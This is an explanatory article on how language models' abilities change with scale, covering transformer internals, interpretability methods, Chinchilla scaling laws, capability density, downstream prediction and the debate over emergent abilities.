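# How language models' abilities change with size, and what it costs to study large models from the inside

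## What are parameters and activations, and what does it mean to study a model's internals?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A chatbot writes its answers by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Developers have built larger and larger models because size improves the predictions, and large models have turned out to have abilities that small ones lack. Researchers disagree about how suddenly these abilities appear as models grow. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computation inside it, and its experiments need more memory, computing and engineering for larger models.

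That research depends on distinguishing two kinds of numbers. *Parameters* are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed afterwards, whatever text the model processes. Someone who downloads a model downloads a file of its parameters. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. They exist only while the model runs, and they differ from text to text.

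### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Interpretability researchers have closely studied a small one called GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". The computation at the final token, "to", works as follows.

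The model looks up "to" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and adds a second row of d numbers for the token's position in the text. The number d is the model's *width*, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. The sum of the two rows is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a vector of length d that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but makes whatever a layer adds available to every later layer.

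The number of layers, L, is the model's *depth*. GPT-2 small has 12. After a step that rescales the vector, each layer makes two additions to the stream x:

x ← x + Attention(x and the streams of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies the stream at "to" by a learned matrix to get a vector called the query, and multiplies the stream at every token so far by another matrix to get the keys. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, is a score for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer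 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head adds to the stream at position i the sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O,

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head copies from there. A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" *attends to* "Mary", in the field's jargon.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. One matrix expands the stream from d numbers to 4d, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and a second matrix reduces the result to d numbers. The 4d numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe each neuron as a pattern detector that adds more of a fixed vector the more strongly the stream matches its pattern.

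After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49% on sentences built like the one about Mary and John. Training adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln p averaged over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 49% gives a loss of 0.71, while guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8.

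### Counting parameters and computation

The walk-through is enough to estimate a model's size. Taken over all heads, an attention layer has four matrices of d × d numbers, for queries, keys, values and output. The MLP has two of d × 4d. Together they make 12d² parameters per layer, so that

N ≈ 12Ld².

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula and leaves the embedding tables out of N. Many newer models have three narrower matrices in the MLP instead of two, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds the same factor of 12 for that design.

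Computing work is counted in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model costs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. That costs about twice as much again as the forward run, and the total comes to 6N per token. For GPT-2 small the rules give:

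| Quantity | Rule | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters without embeddings (N) | 12Ld² | 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million |
| Embedding tables | (vocabulary + positions) × d | (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 ≈ 39 million |
| FLOPs to run, per token | 2N | 170 million |
| FLOPs to train, per token | 6N | 510 million |

The two parameter counts add up to about 124 million. Training the model for one pass through Kaplan and colleagues' dataset of 22.9 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause would finish in a little over three hours.

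The rules are rough for a model this small because they ignore the unembedding step, which takes another 77 million FLOPs per token, and the comparison of each token with up to 1,024 others, which takes another 19 million. Together these add more than half to the 170 million FLOPs that the rules give. The embedding share shrinks in bigger models, since the tables grow with d and the layers with d². The share of computation spent comparing tokens also depends on the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues neglect it on the condition that d is well above one-twelfth of that length. *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists a limit of 256,000 tokens for Mistral AI's model. At that length, d would have to be well above 21,000 if every token is compared with all the others.

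Activations add up quickly too. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total. Each neuron takes a new value at every token, so a text of a thousand tokens produces about 37 million neuron activations.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-2 small is a *dense* model, meaning it uses every parameter in its layers to process every token. Many of the largest recent models are instead *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a layer has several MLPs side by side, called experts, and a small router network selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token.

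The amount of computation per token depends on the active parameters, so the N in the 2N rule becomes 13 billion. Memory use depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts. The gap between total and active parameters has widened as developers moved to more and smaller experts. *Tying the Loop* (2026) counts 128 in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). At the usual two bytes per parameter, it takes up 1.35 terabytes of memory, but it does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 41 billion parameters. The obstacle for a researcher who wants its activations is therefore memory.

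### Open and closed weights

Parameters are also called weights. Mistral Large 3 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Anyone with the hardware to run it can stop the computation at any layer and copy or overwrite an activation. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the parameters on its own servers, and customers send text through a commercial interface (an API) and get text back. The server computes the activations, but the interface does not return them. It also does not return gradients, which many research methods use to measure how sensitive an output is to each internal number. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, attribute this lack of access to companies keeping parameters secret and selling model output as a service through their interfaces.

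More testing from the outside cannot always make up for a lack of access to a model's internals. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a given delay, so no number of these input–output trials can tell them apart. With a recording from one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network.

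### Reading, changing and decomposing activations

The simplest thing to do with activations is to read them. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. To learn whether the stream at "to" contains the repeated name, a researcher would run a few thousand sentences through the model, save the 768 numbers at that position, train the classifier on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. Accurate predictions on the test sentences show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists this limit first among the weaknesses of probing.

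Researchers change activations to learn what they cause. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two sentences, say one about Mary and John and one about other people, and replaces an activation in one run with its counterpart from the other. If the answer changes, that activation helped to cause it. Naseem calls patching the gold standard for causal attribution, but it takes a lot of compute because every activation tested needs its own run. In *steering*, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Quite small edits can be enough to change what the model does. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, forcing three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to a high value makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

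Both methods require the researcher to know where to look, and individual neurons are often poor places to look because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Such crowding is plausible because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 100 times as many neurons have fed into the residual stream as the stream has dimensions. A *feature* is a direction meant to stand for one concept, and decomposing an activation means writing it as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers mostly obtain the list by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is expensive for large models. The sum only approximates the activation, and the label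 someone attaches to a feature can be a guess made after the fact.

### A finished explanation: the indirect-object circuit

The best-known attempt to explain a behaviour is Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification. In 100,000 sentences made from templates, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because the right name must also rank above every other token.) Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

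They found the responsible parts by working backwards from the output, using a form of patching that changes a head's effect along one route at a time. They measured effects on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56. Three heads in the late layers raise this difference most. These *name movers* attend to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. Four *S-inhibition heads* change the name movers' queries to keep them from attending to "John". The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads, active at the second "John", that detect the first one. Including the supporting parts, the *circuit* (the subset of components responsible for a behaviour) has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

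Wang and colleagues then tested their explanation by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The model still achieved 87% of the original logit difference. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance falls equally in both. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or class by class, but a deliberate search for failures found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference. This is partly because some heads are redundant. When they removed all three name movers, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The explanation also leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

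Later work supports the list of heads more than the three-step recipe. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) decomposed the same behaviour into SAE features and found close agreement with the heads. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted the words "Mary was happy" into the sentence, so that both names occur twice and the recipe has no name left to output. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. The circuit alone did better than the whole model, which a faithful explanation should not do. They traced this to the test itself, because removing the rest of the network had left the detecting heads with only "John" to attend to. The new circuit they found on the altered sentences contained all the old heads and a few extra connections.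 So the heads matter, but "discard the repeated name" does not fully describe what they compute.

The task alone doesn't determine the circuit either. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the model's answer when their activations are replaced with those from another sentence. The set contains three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six models are at least 98.9% accurate. Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that a small number of heads act directly on the output there too, but some of them attend to neither name.

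## What improves steadily as language models get larger?

The effect of a model's size on its cross-entropy loss is regular enough to forecast, even though the attention heads that do a task may differ between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, training data or compute. Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they rely on scaling laws fitted to experiments on small models to choose its size.

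### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would have, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model the team trained to test their conclusions.

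The constants they published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts. They dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
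| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Two things pointed to a mistake in the original fit. Its error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Its constants also implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the team's two other methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself used about 20. The original team confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, as the other two methods do.

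### How much a tenfold increase in size buys

With the corrected constants and the training data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla saw, the data term B/D^β is always 0.075. The rest is arithmetic:

| Parameters (N) | A/N^α | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 2.250 | |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 2.053 | 0.197 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.964 | 0.088 |
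| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.925 | 0.040 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the parameter term by 10^−0.3478, or 0.45, so each gain is a little less than half the one before. Training compute, which is about 6ND, goes up tenfold each time. A loss of 2.250 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 10.5%. At 100 billion parameters this rises to 14.0%, and with this much data it would stay at or below 15.1% however many parameters the model had. With the original constants, the first three losses are about 0.05 lower but the gains are almost the same (0.195 and 0.089), so the correction mainly affects how much a developer should expect from more data.

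The last two rows are less certain because the largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The formula itself is also open to doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data and finds nearly the same constants, but reports that two regression methods with no fixed formula fit the data better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two formulas' errors were nearly equal for the farthest extrapolations. None of this contradicts the general pattern of steady, shrinking gains.

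### Size against data and compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget C ≈ 6ND can use it for more parameters (N) or more training tokens (D). The best split is where adding 1% to N would lower the loss as much as adding 1% to D, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, is very close to this split, with values of 0.0283 and 0.0275 for the two sides. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about as much compute to train, but its values are 0.0175 and 0.0483, so it had far more to gain from data than from size. The formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Even a difference this small can evidently matter a good deal, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored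 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

Before Chinchilla, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplying both by about 3.2. They attribute part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the steps taken during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through. A model measured partway through its schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it is.

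This makes a large difference when comparing models by size. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would reach the same loss, with a seventh of the parameters and about two-thirds of the training compute.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model trained past that ratio can be cheaper for a company with many customers. But according to the formula, a model with 1 billion parameters can never get below a loss of 2.174, however much more of the same data it is trained on, while one with 10 billion reaches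 2.131 after only 200 billion tokens. If the smaller model still does better on some test, the reason must be something other than N and D, such as better data, a better design or further training.

### Post-training and reasoning at run time

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is any later training, for example on good answers to instructions or on problems with checkable solutions. It can change scores a great deal with N unchanged, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of scale from published results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a scaling law from about 100 public models without training any, and had to account for large variations between model families. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive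 Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoid this problem by estimating the upper range of scores at each level of pretraining compute. Their curves show the scores a developer could reach with current post-training, and a typical model scores lower.

A model can also do more computation while answering. The simplest way is to let it try several times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 attempts. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer. Another way is to have the model write out a long chain of reasoning first. This helps much less when the answer is a fact that the model either stores or doesn't. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested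 30 models on obscure factual questions with and without such a thinking mode, and found an average gain of only 2.3 percentage points, with results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3.

### Newer small models against older large ones

The model size needed for a given score falls over time because data, design and post-training keep improving. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the rate of this fall in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted the loss on the answers to benchmark questions as a function of N and D. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance, so the team used larger public models to fit a second curve from loss to score. Working backwards through the two curves, from score to loss to size, gives a model's *effective size*, the number of parameters that a reference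 model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match its score. A model's *capability density* is its effective size divided by its actual number of parameters.

Among 29 open base models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM 2.4B, from February 2024, has 35% as many parameters as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, but matched or beat it. In the later journal version, which covers 51 models up to April 2025, the doubling time is 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Taken literally, the 3.5-month figure means the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about eleven per year.

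That figure describes the record holders, not the typical model, and Xiao and colleagues note that it depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. More recent cases fit the same trend, though. Hugging Face's 2026 post *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists a score of 39 for Gemma 4 31B and 33 for the much larger gpt-oss-120B. GLM-4.6, which takes up about 110 gigabytes even after heavy compression, also scores 33.

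Knowledge of facts seems to be the exception. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it has to store each fact, such as the year a particular museum was founded. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and gave them to models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. For a given size, newer models gained only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would imply 1.29. Open models of the same size improved by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a set of questions with short factual answers.

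This is a preprint by a single author, and the design of its test favours large models. Li discarded about 15% of the questions because a larger model got them wrong after a smaller one had got them right, reasoning that such questions are probably ambiguous. Most of them may well be, but the filter also removes any cases where a larger model really does know less. The filter matters less for the comparison over time, which is between models of equal size, so I would put more weight on that result than on the tight fit between size and score.

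Size therefore predicts how much a model knows fairly well, but it predicts reasoning ability poorly unless the models being compared share their data, design and training.

### How large models are in 2026

The largest open-weight models have passed a trillion parameters. Li lists Kimi K2.5 at 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models such as Mistral Large 3 have far fewer active parameters than total parameters, and which count matters depends on the question. Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's factual scores and active parameters explained 41%, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the experts.

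OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models. Outsiders can estimate them from the price and speed of the service, which leaves an uncertainty of at least a factor of two because they don't know the hardware or how many customers share it. Li instead reads the size off the factual score, using the open models as a ruler:

| Closed model | Estimated parameters | 90% range |
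|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Even these ranges are probably too narrow at the top, because the method was calibrated on only two open models above a trillion parameters. Another weakness is that the method counts declining to answer as not knowing. It gives about 1.3 trillion parameters for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the difference from the last row to the newer model declining more often. The estimates make it plausible that some closed models are larger than any open one, but they can't establish the size of any particular model.

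### From loss to scores on particular tasks

People want to know whether the next language model will pass an exam or write working code, which is much harder to predict than its loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to look for the point where predictability is lost.

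Evaluators usually score a multiple-choice question by taking the probability the model gives each listed answer, rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, and marking the question as correct if the right answer has the highest share. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer improves, but its score falls from 1 to 0. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the specific wrong answers too.

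On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities across the listed answers reduced this share to 40%, and converting the result into right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Using a smoother score did not restore the correlations, because that score also depended on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

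Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but often not enough. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret or rose abruptly. Results also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing that text changed which of two training datasets seemed better.

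*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that, when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a formula with two fitted constants predicts accuracy directly from the training budget. Its experiments went up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which models pretrained on the same data had the same abilities when they had the same loss, even if their sizes, designs and tokenizers differed.

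These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable only if its score follows a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, so they class even a smooth S-shaped curve as irregular. They also found that one task, BoolQ, seemed to have no trend in a second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Prediction seems to work best within one family of models trained in the same way and over a wide enough range of sizes. Forecasts for a different family or a new dataset are much less reliable.

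Several teams have tried to improve on using a single curve to predict task scores from average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information and that no simple formula fits every task. They train a neural network to make the forecast. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* first groups tasks by how their difficulty changes with scale.

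Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, borrow a method from school testing. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty z and a number d for how sharply it separates strong from weak models. The expected probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z))),

and θ rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. With d = 1 and z = 1, an increase in θ from 0 to 2 takes p from 27% to 73%. Once earlier models have revealed the difficulties, a few well-chosen questions are enough to place a new one.

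The team tested this on 6,612 saved training stages of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They wanted to predict which mixtures would produce the best model at 1 billion parameters. With 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks, the method did about as well as the best conventional method on three benchmarks and better on four. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose questions are too similar in difficulty to distinguish between models.

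Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (21 May 2026) presents the method as greatly reducing the computing needed to predict how the largest models will turn out, but the method reduces only the number of test questions. A developer still has to train all the small models. The training experiments stop at 1 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest open models. The method also needs existing results for the same benchmark, so it is of little use for an ability that no earlier model has shown.

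### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call *inverse scaling*. This can happen even when the loss improves, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and a test may measure something unusual. For example, the task might be to finish "All that glitters is not" with any word except "gold". A model large enough to have learned the proverb would be more likely to answer "gold", and so fail, than one too small to have learned it.

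A still larger model might follow the instruction and score well again. Scores that first fall and then rise with size are *U-shaped*, and *Small-Scale Experiments* cites Wei and colleagues (2023) for this pattern alongside McKenzie and colleagues (2023) for inverse scaling. This pattern makes a decline among small models hard to interpret. A researcher who tested three models on the falling side of the curve could reasonably expect larger models to keep getting worse, and couldn't tell from the scores where performance would start to improve.

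The decline can also depend on how researchers set up the test. In the data that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed, scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly as the loss improved. In a second study that used some of the same training datasets, scores on the test improved smoothly. The two studies differed in model design, task wording and the number of answer choices.

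## Do some abilities appear suddenly at a certain size?

On some tests, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and larger models score well above that level. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend in smaller models' scores. If they are right, testing today's models gives little assurance about what the next one will be able to do, including anything dangerous. Other researchers soon disputed both the suddenness and the unpredictability.

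### The cases from 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly plotted other people's results against the compute used in training. The main examples come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The models received *few-shot prompts*, which put a few solved examples before the question and involve no further training.

| Task | Still at chance level | Clearly above chance |
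|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | Smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOPs), LaMDA with 68 billion (10²³) |
| The MMLU exam | Models up to about 10 billion parameters (10²² FLOPs) | Models with 70 to 280 billion (3 to 5 × 10²³) |
| Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴) |

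Word in Context is the most striking example. When GPT-3 failed at it, OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model with the same basic design as GPT-3, later succeeded.

Some techniques also helped only large models. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering beat a direct answer only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped models of around 100 billion. However, training a model to write down its intermediate steps in eight-digit addition helped even at 40 million parameters.

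### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then p⁵, while the expected number of wrong tokens is 5(1 − p).

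| Probability that a token is right (p) | Probability that the whole answer is right (p⁵) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

An earlier improvement in p from 0.2 to 0.5 would have raised the exact score only from 0.0003 to 0.03, which most people would read as no progress. The size of the test matters too. When p is 0.3, the model gets the whole answer right 0.24% of the time, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

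To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token on the task falls as a power law, (N/c)^α with α negative. Since p is e to the power of minus the loss, the accuracy on an answer of length L is

exp(−L(N/c)^α).

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition fit this formula surprisingly well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives them as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the formula holds, −ln(accuracy) is a power law in N. Its values for the two smaller models are 4.6 and 2.5, and extending the power law from these to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%. The forecast is rough, because a true score of 0.5% or 1.5% for the smallest model would change it to 81% or 63%. Still, anyone who trusted the formula would have expected a very large improvement. The jump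 also looks sharper than it might because the comparison includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

### Experiments on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer), the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

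For other model families, they had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench is a collection of over 200 tests written by many contributors, with 39 preferred metrics. The emergent abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under only four of the 39. Exact string match and right-or-wrong grading of multiple-choice questions accounted for more than 92% of them. Common metrics would probably top the list anyway, so that percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two. A more direct test used tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives to the options.

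Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that searching so many results would turn up some jumps by chance. The 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million.

Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, such as 0.003, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly.

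The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps on Wei and colleagues' list. The paper explicitly leaves open whether language models have some truly emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved with size even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought the metric was at best part of the explanation, because it did not account for why the scores jumped or at what size.

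*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also raises a practical objection, which is that the results people care about are often all-or-nothing. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A government that wants to know when a model will be able to write working malware gets little reassurance from learning that the probability of each token rose smoothly. The smooth curve is a useful early warning only if someone measures it and knows how success depends on it. Quanta Magazine (2024) likewise reported that other scientists did not think the mirage paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

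### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the metric does not fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and used 12 datasets to test each model at several points during training. When they plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size, the three models scored nearly the same at equal loss.

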